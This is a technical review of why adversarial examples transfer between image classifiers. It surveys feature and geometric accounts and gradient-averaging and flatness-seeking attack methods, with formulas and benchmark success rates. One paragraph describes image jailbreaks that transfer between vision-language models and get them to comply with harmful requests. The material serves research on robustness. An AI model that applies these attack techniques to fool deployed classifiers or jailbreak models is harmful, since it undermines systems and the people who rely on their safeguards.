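Transfer needs only loosely aligned gradients, but this doesn't explain why separately trained networks have them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the cause is patterns in image datasets that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a network trained only for accuracy uses them because they also work on new images. Two networks trained on similar data probably learn many of the same patterns, so a perturbation that reverses them for one network also reverses them for the other. Ilyas and colleagues suggested that this is why Tramèr and colleagues found perturbation directions that fool two models at once.

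### Robust and non-robust features

Suppose there are two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that for some $\rho > 0$

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho .$$

It is robust if it still correlates with the label after the attacker has chosen the worst perturbation from the permitted set $\Delta$, so that for some $\gamma > 0$

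$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, an image might have two normally distributed measurements. The large one averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1. The small one averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The sign of the large measurement gives the right class for 84% of images, and the sign of the small one for 99.4%. If an attacker can change each measurement by 0.1, the large one's correlation with the label only falls from 0.71 to 0.64, but the small one's goes from 0.93 to −0.93. The most accurate linear classifier still gives the small measurement 125 times as much weight. Any other classifier fitted to enough of the same data would give the measurements similar weights, so the same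 perturbation would fool it too.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, called this definition vacuous. For every robust feature, one can construct a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that their definitions don't fully capture the intuitive idea but argued that their experiments support a stronger claim than the definitions express.

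### Training on images with apparently wrong labels

The main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain information that helps classify ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues first trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way. For each training image, they chose a new label and ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network give the image that label. The perturbation had an $L_2$ length of at most 0.5, or about 2.3/255 per pixel value. They stored the altered image with the new label, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". Finally, they trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered test images with their true labels.

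To a person, almost every training label looks wrong. In one version of the experiment, the new labels were random. In the other, every class received the label of the next class, so a network that relied on what people see would learn the wrong label for each class and do worse than guessing on the true test labels. If the perturbations exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network should learn nothing that helps on the test set.

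| Labels in the training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered images, labels shifted by one class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Restricted ImageNet groups part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs and insects, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Random guessing would therefore be right about 10% of the time on either dataset.

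The result for shifted labels is better evidence than the one for random labels. A perturbation towards "cat" may add faint traces of what people recognise as a cat. When the labels are random, nothing else visible predicts them, so the new network can learn from these traces. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage* with a linear classifier restricted to ten robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random labels, but 6.81% after training on the shifted ones. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but the original experiment's CIFAR-10 accuracy was 63.3%, so these traces may account for a larger share than he suggested. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that this concern was one of their main reasons for including the shifted labels.

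With shifted labels, the new network scored 43.7% on the true labels of the test set and 16.2% on the shifted ones, so it had mostly learned from the perturbations. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues then built the altered images on an adversarially trained network, whose predictions seldom change under such small perturbations. The new network trained on these images scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, which supports their reading. Without the non-robust features, it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

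Wallace (2019) interpreted the experiment differently in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*. He trained a network on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it also generalised to the original test set. He concluded that the experiment is a special case of learning from a model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues replied that such errors also reflect features the model has learned. If a model calls a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, a new network trained on that mistake learns the same association, which helps it recognise real frogs. On this reading, Wallace's result is compatible with the feature account, but it also shows that a network can learn from false labels without any adversarial perturbation.

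To test whether these features explain transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the images with shifted labels. Architectures that then scored higher on the ordinary test set were also the ones whose ordinarily trained networks were fooled more often by adversarial examples built on the original ResNet-50. The same pattern held for targeted attacks. We would expect this if transfer depends on learning the same non-robust features. But with only five architectures and one surrogate, a general resemblance to ResNet-50 could also have produced both results.

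### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also find adversarial examples that don't transfer. He attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, which we can call $f$, with the help of ten other ResNet-18s, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained from different random starting weights. Instead of only lowering the loss of $f$ for the chosen wrong label $y_{targ}$, he minimised

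$$L(f, x, y_{targ}) + \mathbb{E}_i\,[\,L(f_i, x, y)\,] .$$

The second term rewards images that the other ten networks still classify correctly. With a budget of 8/255, 98.6% of the resulting examples fooled $f$, but only 0.8% made a newly trained ResNet-18 give the chosen wrong label. Ordinary PGD examples had success rates of 99.6% on $f$ and 52.1% on the new network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples that don't directly use non-robust features "adversarial bugs", blind spots specific to one set of weights.

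Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with shifted labels on both kinds of example:

| Examples used for training | Limit | Accuracy on true labels (%) | Accuracy on shifted labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Built not to transfer | $L_\infty$, 8/255 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary PGD | $L_2$, 2.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Built not to transfer | $L_2$, 2.5 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

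When the examples didn't transfer, the new network learned almost nothing about the true labels. Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the result. They had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and they noted that Nakkiran's examples fit the trend they had found across the five architectures, in which lower transfer went with lower accuracy.

The result depends partly on the method. Minimising the other networks' loss for the true label can strengthen that label's features, so the altered images may train a new network to associate the original class more strongly with the shifted label. That may be why accuracy on the shifted labels rose from 40.4% to 75.9%. Engstrom and colleagues argued that their networks relied more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones, because the networks scored 43.7% on the true labels and 16.2% on the shifted ones. The row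 for ordinary PGD with the $L_\infty$ limit shows the opposite pattern in Nakkiran's test. The perturbations still contained useful information, but how much a new network relies on it depends on the attack.

Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which, on any reasonable definition, no useful feature is fragile. Each image is almost entirely black (pixel values around −1) or almost entirely white (around +1), with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its prediction for almost every test image. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Overfitting to noisy labels can therefore cause adversarial examples even when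 the data contains no non-robust features, as Engstrom and colleagues agreed.

### Features that work for only one way of training

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features are useful outside ordinary classification. They used a second dataset from the 2019 paper that introduced the one with apparently wrong labels. To build this second dataset, one alters an unrelated image until a trained network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to a chosen training image, then gives it the training image's label. The result contains mainly the non-robust features the network uses if the network had ordinary training, and mainly robust features if it was adversarially trained.

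Li and colleagues trained new networks on these images with supervised classification and with three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair, masked image modelling to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on top of each network and divided its accuracy by the accuracy that the same method achieved with ordinary images. These are the ratios for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller set with 200 classes:

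| Training method | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised classification | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Diffusion | 0.861 | 0.141 |
| Contrastive learning | 0.775 | 0.074 |

On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training. The non-robust features they extracted from the networks trained without labels did not carry over to other methods either.

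Adversarial examples followed the same pattern. They transferred well among three supervised networks, a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3, but poorly between a supervised ResNet-50 and one trained by contrastive learning, even though the architecture was the same. Li and colleagues also attacked two ResNet-18s using either the classification loss or the contrastive loss, and found that raising one loss had little effect on the other.

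These results contradict the idea that all networks trained on the same images learn the same non-robust features. Networks seem to share these features only when they also learn in a similar way. The results are still consistent with the claim that non-robust features predict labels, since the supervised networks in the table learned from them quite well. Supervised learning is also the relevant case for most transfer attacks, in which the surrogate and the victim are both supervised classifiers.

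*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesises that many non-robust features respond to small but highly predictive parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a perturbation that looks like noise may still alter a meaningful part of the image, and the line between robust and non-robust features is less sharp than the definitions imply.

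### Alignment before the networks have learned anything

BenShmuel (2022), in *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, found signs of transfer before networks could classify better than chance, which is earlier than expected if transfer comes from learning the same useful features. He trained pairs of networks to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10 and measured the angle between their adversarial perturbations after every update. The angle was nearly 90 degrees with random starting weights and fell below 40 degrees after a single update, even though each network's update used a different batch of 128 images. Both networks were still at 50% accuracy; one began to improve at the third update and the other at the tenth. He reported the same effect for convolutional networks and for a VGG-11 trained to tell goldfish from white sharks.

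BenShmuel's explanation concerns the first layer. In fully connected networks, the first update changed the weights of different neurons in similar directions. The average angle between two networks was about 74 to 76 degrees, compared with about 89 for unrelated directions. The adversarial perturbation pointed partly along those weights. The effect was stronger with Adam, a common training algorithm whose first step moves every weight up or down by nearly the same amount. The updates are probably similar because each first-layer neuron's update is a weighted sum of the images in the batch, and photographs have a lot in common whatever they show. BenShmuel expected the effect even for data that a network cannot learn, such as random noise.

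These angles are weaker evidence of transfer than they appear, because BenShmuel replaced every angle $a$ above 90 degrees with $180 - a$. Two perturbations that point in nearly opposite directions therefore count as well aligned, although one of them would lower the other network's loss. He also didn't measure how often an example built on one network fooled the other. And an accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that a network has learned nothing, since it can begin to separate cats from dogs and still score 50% by giving every image the same label. The experiment does show that two networks can have related gradients for reasons that have little to do with useful features. How much of this early alignment survives in fully trained networks is a separate question, though BenShmuel thought it could have lasting effects.

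### Attacks on pixels and attacks on internal representations

Each layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers from the image, called a representation. Two networks can respond to the same patterns in an image and still represent them very differently. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argued that an attack that alters a representation directly therefore usually transfers only if the two networks' representations happen to be aligned. An attack on the input can transfer without this alignment because both networks receive the same kind of input.

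They proved this for a simple case. One network computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its representation. A second has the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the output weights $Q^T w$, where $Q$ is any invertible matrix. The matrices cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every image, and a perturbation of the image changes both outputs by the same amount. But if the attacker adds $\delta$ to the representation instead, the first output changes by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$.

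If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection, we can calculate how much of the attack survives. The best attack on the first network within an $L_2$ limit points along $w$, and the ratio of its effect on the second network to its effect on the first is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\|w\|_2^2} = \cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. The ratio is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ for a representation of $H$ numbers. For $H = 512$ that is 3.5%. The chance that the second network suffers even a fifth of the effect, in either direction, is below 1 in 10,000.

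Gupta and colleagues then trained ten ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy, identical except for the random seed. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks assign all of them to another chosen class. They optimised it on one, three, five or seven of the networks and applied it either to the pixels or to the representation at one of four layers. Pixel perturbations succeeded on the other networks about as often as on the attacked ones, or slightly less often. Representation perturbations worked on the attacked networks but succeeded much less often on the others, though those at the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the representations had not yet diverged much.

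The $L_\infty$ limits ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the smallest limit is four times the usual one for ImageNet, and the largest would let the attacker replace the whole image. The pixel attacks may have added visible features of the target class, so their success is weak evidence about non-robust features in particular.

The same distinction may explain why two earlier studies found that image jailbreaks did not transfer between vision-language models, which answer questions about images. An image jailbreak is an altered image that gets a model to comply with harmful requests. Many of these models attach a separate image network to a language model, so Gupta and colleagues regard an altered image as closer to an attack on the language model's representations. They optimised text on two of 16 such models at a time and tested it on the other 14, where its success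 rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Image jailbreaks also transferred when the models' representations were similar enough.

For image classifiers, the proof means that two networks can share adversarial examples if they respond similarly to changes in the pixels, even if they differ internally. This fits Ilyas's definition of a feature as a function of the image rather than a particular neuron. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, also cites work that fits, showing that different ImageNet models do not have similar weights.

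### Which tests separate geometry from features?

The geometric and feature accounts are compatible, since shared features would produce aligned gradients. They differ on what a perturbation must do to transfer. In the geometric account, it only has to raise both models' losses, and its direction may be useless for classifying ordinary images. In the feature account, it has to change patterns that predict the label, so a new network should be able to learn from it.

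Training on altered images with shifted labels tests this difference directly. Ordinary PGD examples transfer, and a new network trained on them learns something about the true labels, but neither is true of Nakkiran's examples. Both results favour the feature account, but geometry can also explain the lack of transfer, because Nakkiran's method searches for a direction that doesn't raise the other networks' losses. If perturbations transferred widely but a new network learned nothing from them, that would be evidence for geometry alone. To look for such perturbations, a researcher could build them on a network from BenShmuel's experiment after its first update, measure how often they fool fully trained victims, and then use them in the experiment with shifted labels.

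When two accurate networks rely on different patterns in the same images, the feature account predicts little transfer, as seen with Tramèr's altered 3s and 7s and with Li's supervised and contrastive networks. The geometric account makes no prediction until someone measures the gradients. If those networks had well-aligned gradients and still didn't share adversarial examples, differences in gradient size or in the curvature of the loss would have to explain it. If their gradients were nearly unrelated, both accounts would fit, and the difference in features would explain why the gradients weren't aligned.

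## Why do the strongest attacks on one network often transfer poorly?

An attack that takes ten small steps along the surrogate's gradient almost always fools the surrogate, but the resulting image may transfer worse than one made in a single large step. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the ten-step attack (I-FGSM) fooled the ResNet-50 surrogate on 99.6% of images, while the single-step attack (FGSM) fooled it on 49.2%. Against VGG-16, however, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% of images and I-FGSM on 36.5%. FGSM also did better against each of the other eleven unseen models.

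The size of the perturbation may explain part of the difference. FGSM moves every pixel value by the full budget, whereas the steps of an iterative attack partly cancel out because their signs keep flipping. Zhu, Ren and colleagues measured an average change of 10 to 11 per pixel value for five iterative attacks with a budget of 16 (*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Gradient Relevance Attack*). But one of the five was MI-FGSM, which beats FGSM on VGG-16 (57.9%) and on average across the unseen models. A smaller perturbation can therefore transfer better than a larger one, so the direction of the perturbation must matter too.

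### Overfitting to the surrogate

The usual explanation is that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate. Lin and colleagues compared building an adversarial example to training a network, and Wang and He based their attack in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* on this comparison. The pixels correspond to the weights, the surrogate to the training data, and the victim to the test data. Fooling the surrogate is like accuracy on the training data, and transfer is like generalisation. On this view, I-FGSM resembles a network that has memorised its training set. Zhu and colleagues describe FGSM as underfitting, since a single gradient step often fails to fool even the surrogate.

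The comparison with overfitting is imperfect because training and test data usually come from the same source, whereas a vision transformer is not a random draw from the source that produced ResNet-50. An attack that doesn't overfit to the surrogate may still fail because the victim is too different from it.

Overfitting is also consistent with a gradient that has a small component shared between the networks and a large one specific to the surrogate. Each step of I-FGSM mostly follows the surrogate-specific component, which has little effect on the victim. Combining gradients from several points may cancel some of that component.

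### Momentum and neighbourhood sampling

Momentum is the remedy that takes the least computation. MI-FGSM keeps a running total of gradients, in which entries that change sign from step to step partly cancel. This raises the average success rate on the twelve unseen models from 21.7% to 33.1% without any extra gradient computations. But Wang and He pointed out that all the gradients in the total come from points on the attack's own path, and in 2021 they proposed also using gradients from the surrounding area.

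Their method, VMI-FGSM, draws $N$ random neighbours $x_i$ of an image $x$, changing each pixel value by up to $\beta\varepsilon$, and computes

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla J(x_i,y) - \nabla J(x,y) .$$

They call $V$ the gradient variance, although it is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. The attack adds the $V$ from the previous step to the current gradient before it updates the momentum:

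$$g_{t+1} = \mu \cdot g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x^{adv}_t,y) + V(x^{adv}_{t-1})}{\|\nabla J(x^{adv}_t,y) + V(x^{adv}_{t-1})\|_1} .$$

Wang and He set $N = 20$ and $\beta = 1.5$, so the neighbours can differ from the current image by up to 24/255 per pixel value, which is more than the whole budget. The budget doesn't apply to the neighbours because they are only used to compute gradients. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Inception-v4 misclassified 71.7% of the VMI-FGSM examples and 43.6% of the MI-FGSM examples. In the 2026 benchmark, the gain on VGG-16 was smaller, from 57.9% to 70.8%.

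Averaging gradients over neighbouring points could help by shrinking the surrogate-specific component. If that component changes randomly from one point to the next while the shared component stays the same, averaging 20 gradients keeps the shared component at full length but shrinks the specific one to $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 22%, of its length. A cosine of 0.024 between a single gradient and the victim's gradient would then rise to 0.089. The real gain will be smaller because gradients at neighbouring points are not completely independent.

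VMI-FGSM loses part of the benefit of averaging. Its corrected gradient is the average gradient around the previous image plus the change in the gradient from the previous image to the current one. Averaging does not reduce the surrogate-specific component of that change, because the change is the difference between two single gradients. Wang and colleagues print the formula with $V(x^{adv}_t)$ instead of $V(x^{adv}_{t-1})$, in which case the current gradient cancels out and only the neighbourhood average remains.

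The attack by Zhu and colleagues, called GRA, uses neighbours of the current image. Let $G$ be the current gradient and $\bar G$ the average gradient of 20 neighbours. GRA combines them according to their cosine $s$:

$$s = \frac{G \cdot \bar G}{\|G\|_2 \, \|\bar G\|_2}, \qquad G^{w} = s\,G + (1-s)\,\bar G .$$

GRA relies mainly on the current gradient when the two gradients agree, and on the average when they disagree, because the average reflects 20 points instead of one. The combined gradient $G^w$ then replaces the ordinary gradient in MI-FGSM. GRA reaches 84.6% on VGG-16, but the weighting may not explain all of that result, because Zhu and colleagues also widened the neighbourhood to $3.5\varepsilon$ and shortened the steps for pixels whose signs keep flipping.

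The simplest version drops the weighting and uses only the average. Niu, Xie and colleagues tested it in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and eight other networks as victims. They report that it succeeded on 63.7% of images on average, compared with 28.6% for MI-FGSM and 48.1% for VMI-FGSM on the same victims. We would expect it to do better than VMI-FGSM if the single gradients in VMI-FGSM bring back some of the surrogate-specific component, although a difference in neighbourhood size could also have contributed. Later attacks use a related idea, averaging over transformed copies of the image.

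### The search for flat maxima

A flat maximum is a point of high loss whose surroundings also have high loss. The idea comes from research on training, which has linked better generalisation to weights whose surroundings also have low loss. If the victim's loss surface looks like the surrogate's but is shifted slightly, an image on a narrow peak of the surrogate's surface may have a low loss on the victim, while an image on a broad plateau probably still has a high loss.

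Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) turns this idea into a nested search:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \rho} \; J(x^{adv}+n,\,y) .$$

The inner search finds the point with the lowest loss within distance $\rho$ of the adversarial example. The outer search then changes the example to raise the loss at that point.

Another attack, PGN (short for penalising gradient norm), looks for points where the loss is high and the gradient is short. In its simplest form, the attacker maximises $J(x) - \lambda\|\nabla J(x)\|_2$. The gradient of the penalty depends on the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives, which is far too large to compute for an image. PGN estimates its effect from two ordinary gradients. Write $g$ for the gradient at $x$ and $g^-$ for the gradient a short distance $a$ downhill, at $x - a\,g/\|g\|_2$. The direction of the step is then

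$$g - \lambda\,\frac{Hg}{\|g\|_2} \;\approx\; g - \frac{\lambda}{a}\,(g - g^-) \;=\; (1-\delta)\,g + \delta\,g^- , \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda}{a} .$$

The flatness penalty thus becomes a weighted average of two gradients. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* runs PGN with $\delta = 0.5$, which weights the two gradients equally, and with 20 random neighbours per step.

MEF, the most successful attack of this kind in the benchmark, also alternates between an inner minimisation and an outer maximisation. It samples points to approximate the worst neighbourhood around the example, and it reuses gradients from the outer search in the inner one. The benchmark's results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate are as follows, with the last column calculated from the figures of Wang and colleagues:

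| Attack | VGG-16 (%) | ViT (%) | Published average, 13 models (%) | Average of the 12 unseen models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 7.5 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 14.5 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 31.9 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| RAP | 87.8 | 23.8 | 53.6 | 49.8 |
| GRA | 84.6 | 46.3 | 67.9 | 65.4 |
| PGN | 88.7 | 50.1 | 70.6 | 68.2 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 68.4 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

All seven attacks fool the surrogate, ResNet-50, on at least 97.5% of images, but some transfer very well and others very poorly. An attacker therefore can't use this success rate to predict how well an attack will transfer.

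The comparison favours the methods that sample, because they compute more gradients. Every attack takes ten steps, but MI-FGSM computes only 10 gradients per image, while with 20 neighbours per step VMI-FGSM and GRA each compute 210 and PGN computes 400. The order of the best attacks may also depend on their settings. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, an attack that uses the same kind of sampling as MEF did worse than PGN. For example, it scored 40.9% from ResNet-50 to a vision transformer, compared with 47.7% for PGN.

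### Changing the surrogate instead of the attack

An attacker can also change the surrogate instead of the attack. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) used ResNet-50s with different amounts of adversarial training as surrogates for 300-step targeted attacks with the usual budget of 16/255. Against convolutional victims, the best surrogate was one trained to resist perturbations with an $L_2$ length of only 0.1, although the attack's own perturbations can be over 200 times as long.

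| Adversarial training of the surrogate | VGG-16 (%) | ViT (%) | CLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| $L_2$ length 0.1 | 78.8 | 33.4 | 11.2 |
| $L_2$ length 1 | 62.4 | 36.0 | 26.7 |

CLIP learned to match images with captions, so it differs from the surrogate in training as well as architecture. Stronger adversarial training of the surrogate made attacks transfer better to CLIP and ViT but worse to VGG-16. Against victims that were themselves adversarially trained, attacks succeeded substantially more often as the surrogate became more robust.

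Springer and colleagues explain this by the features each network uses. A slightly robust network still uses many of the non-robust features that ordinary networks rely on. With more adversarial training, it begins to ignore them, so an attack on it no longer changes them. To test this explanation, they built perturbations to alter all the features in the surrogate's last hidden layer, not just its label. Perturbations built on slightly robust surrogates changed other networks' features in a similar way much more often than those built on ordinary or more robust surrogates. However, all the surrogates were ResNet-50s, because training robust ImageNet networks of other designs would have taken too much computation.

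*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* reports the same rise and fall on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and attributes it to two opposing effects. More adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, which helps transfer. The paper measures smoothness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which is the strongest curvature of the loss around an image. But more adversarial training also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary victims, which hurts transfer. The paper hypothesizes that this happens because adversarial examples lie outside the distribution of natural images, so a surrogate trained on them learns from different data than the victim does.

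To check this hypothesis, the paper trained surrogates with four common ways of altering the training data: blending images, pasting a piece of one image into another, hiding part of an image, and softening the labels. All four made the surrogates' gradients less similar to the victim's and made transfer worse. The methods that gave the surrogate the best accuracy on new images gave the worst transfer. A surrogate's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well attacks on it will transfer.

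Fine-tuning can also bring the surrogate's gradients closer to those of the data distribution. The DRA attack keeps training the surrogate to classify images, but penalises the distance between the gradient of the model's log conditional density and the corresponding gradient for real images of a class. The gradient of a log density points towards more typical images, so moving an image in the opposite direction makes it less typical of its class. Any victim that has learned the class well should respond to that change.

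In the benchmark, DRA succeeds on 96.8% of images against VGG-16. Its published average of 86.4% (85.8% on the twelve unseen models) is higher than that of any attack in the earlier table. Its lead is especially large on defended models. The adversarially trained victim misclassifies 70.8% of the DRA examples but only 47.6% of the MEF examples. AWT, which adjusts the surrogate's weights to make it smoother and the maxima flatter, has a published average of 74.4%, about the same as the flatness-seeking attacks that don't change the surrogate. Matching the data distribution evidently helped more than smoothing, although DRA's fine-tuning may also have made the surrogate smoother.

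### Does flatness cause transfer?

The success of PGN and MEF is consistent with flatness causing transfer, but flat maxima could also be a by-product of whatever does cause it. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* gives a theoretical argument for a causal role. If $J$ is the surrogate's loss and $J'$ the victim's, its inequality has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_n\big[J'(x^{adv}+n)\big] \;\ge\; J(x^{adv}) - \Psi(x^{adv}) - D .$$

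The left-hand side is the victim's average loss in a neighbourhood of the adversarial example. $\Psi$ increases as the surrogate's loss becomes less flat in that neighbourhood, and $D$ is the largest difference between the two models' losses there. The victim's guaranteed loss is therefore higher when the surrogate's loss is high, the neighbourhood is flat and the two models are similar.

This doesn't prove that flatness is necessary, because transfer depends on the victim's loss at the example itself. If the two losses differ by at most $D$ at every point of the neighbourhood, then $J'(x^{adv}) \ge J(x^{adv}) - D$, without any flatness term. Flatness becomes useful when $D$ is large but the two surfaces still have similar shapes, as in the example of the shifted peak. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) includes a theorem in which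 flatness improves transfer, provided that the attacker limits the difference between the surrogates and the victim.

The paper on deceptive flatness argues that existing attacks also measure flatness badly. RAP limits the largest drop in loss within the neighbourhood, but according to the paper, it can get stuck in a poor region if its search steps or radius are too small. PGN, which limits the length of the gradients in the neighbourhood, addresses this problem but can stop in a flat area next to a steep slope, which the paper calls deceptive flatness. But the drop in loss can never exceed the $L_2$ radius of the neighbourhood times the length of the longest gradient in it. If PGN kept every gradient in the neighbourhood short, there would be no steep slope inside it. Deceptive flatness therefore probably results from checking too few points or too small an area.

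The paper's own attack, AFA, combines both measures. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the same six victims, the average success rates calculated from the paper's figures are 58.5% for plain neighbourhood sampling, 63.3% for PGN and 67.5% for AFA without its special sampling method. However, AFA sums four gradients per neighbour instead of using one. With the settings listed, each of the two flatness terms has a weight of only about 0.0016, compared with 1 for each of the four gradients. Most of the improvement over plain sampling probably comes from the extra gradients. Some of these are taken at points slightly downhill, where raising the loss could also make the maximum flatter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of flatness from the effect of averaging.

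Even plain sampling has this problem. For random neighbours, the average gradient is the gradient of the average loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla J(x+r)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[J(x+r)\big] .$$

An attacker who follows the gradient averaged over sampled points near the input climbs a smoothed version of the loss surface, on which narrow peaks disappear. Sampling may improve transfer because it leads to a flatter maximum, because it removes some of the surrogate-specific component from each step, or for both reasons.

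The benchmark provides some evidence that averaging matters more than an explicit search for flatness. RAP beats GRA on VGG-16, but on ViT it reaches only 23.8%, compared with 46.3% for GRA, which has no flatness objective. The GNP attack penalises long gradients but, as Wang and colleagues describe it, doesn't sample neighbours. It averages 38.9% on the unseen models, only 5.8 percentage points more than MI-FGSM and far below PGN's 68.2%.

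Niu and colleagues argue that the search for flatness can also lower the maximum itself. In their plots, PGN produces a flatter loss surface than plain sampling, but with a lower peak. Their targeted attacks show a similar cost. After ten steps, MI-FGSM had made the surrogate choose the intended label for 98.1% of images, while PGN had done so for only 49.5%. To keep the loss high, they place each new neighbour on the uphill side of the current image, according to the gradient at the previous neighbour:

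$$\hat x_i = x^{adv}_t + |p_i| \odot \mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_{i-1}) .$$

Here $p_i$ is random noise, $\tilde g_{i-1}$ is the gradient at the previous neighbour, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The noise determines how far each pixel value moves, and the gradient determines whether it moves up or down. Some rescaling methods use a different kind of chain, in which each neighbour is the starting point for the next.

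Using the uphill neighbours raised the average success rate on the eight victims from 63.7% to 79.9%, compared with 73.8% for PGN. When Niu and colleagues chose the uphill side from the sum of all earlier gradients instead of the latest one, the rate fell to 58.8%. They attribute the drop to less varied sampling, because the first few gradients then influence every later neighbour. Their results support the view that a high loss matters as well as a flat neighbourhood. The evidence on flatness is weaker because it consists of loss plots along random directions, averaged over 32 examples, and most random directions barely change a network's loss.

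Experiments with modified surrogates also suggest that smoothness is not enough for good transfer. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* compared training surrogates with a penalty on input gradients to training them with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for low-loss weights whose neighbouring weights also have low loss. The gradient penalty produced smoother surrogates than SAM, but attacks made on them didn't always transfer better, because the SAM surrogates had gradients more similar to those of other networks. Combining the two methods worked best.

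To isolate the effect of flatness, a researcher would need adversarial examples that have the same surrogate loss and perturbation size, are built from the same number of gradients, and differ only in how flat the loss is around them. An easier test would be to take a single FGSM step along the average gradient of many neighbours of the original image. This attack doesn't search for a maximum, so if it transferred better than ordinary FGSM, the most likely reason would be that it steps in a better direction.

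## What does taking the sign of the gradient do to an attack step?

Averaging gradients over several points can improve an attack's direction, but the attacker still needs a rule for turning that direction into pixel changes. Most of the attacks compared so far finish by taking the sign of each component, so a pixel value with a gradient of 0.5 moves exactly as far as one with a gradient of 0.0001. Whether this discards useful information depends largely on whether the $L_\infty$ or the $L_2$ norm limits the perturbation.

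### The steepest step under each limit

Let $g$ again be the surrogate's input gradient, so that a small perturbation $\delta$ raises the surrogate's loss by approximately $\delta \cdot g$. If no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the attacker can maximise the contribution of each pixel value separately:

$$\delta \cdot g = \sum_i \delta_i g_i \;\le\; \sum_i \varepsilon |g_i| = \varepsilon \|g\|_1 .$$

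Each term is largest when $\delta_i = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. The best step is therefore $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$, which gains $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. The magnitude of $g_i$ determines how much the attacker gains by changing pixel value $i$, but not how far to change it.

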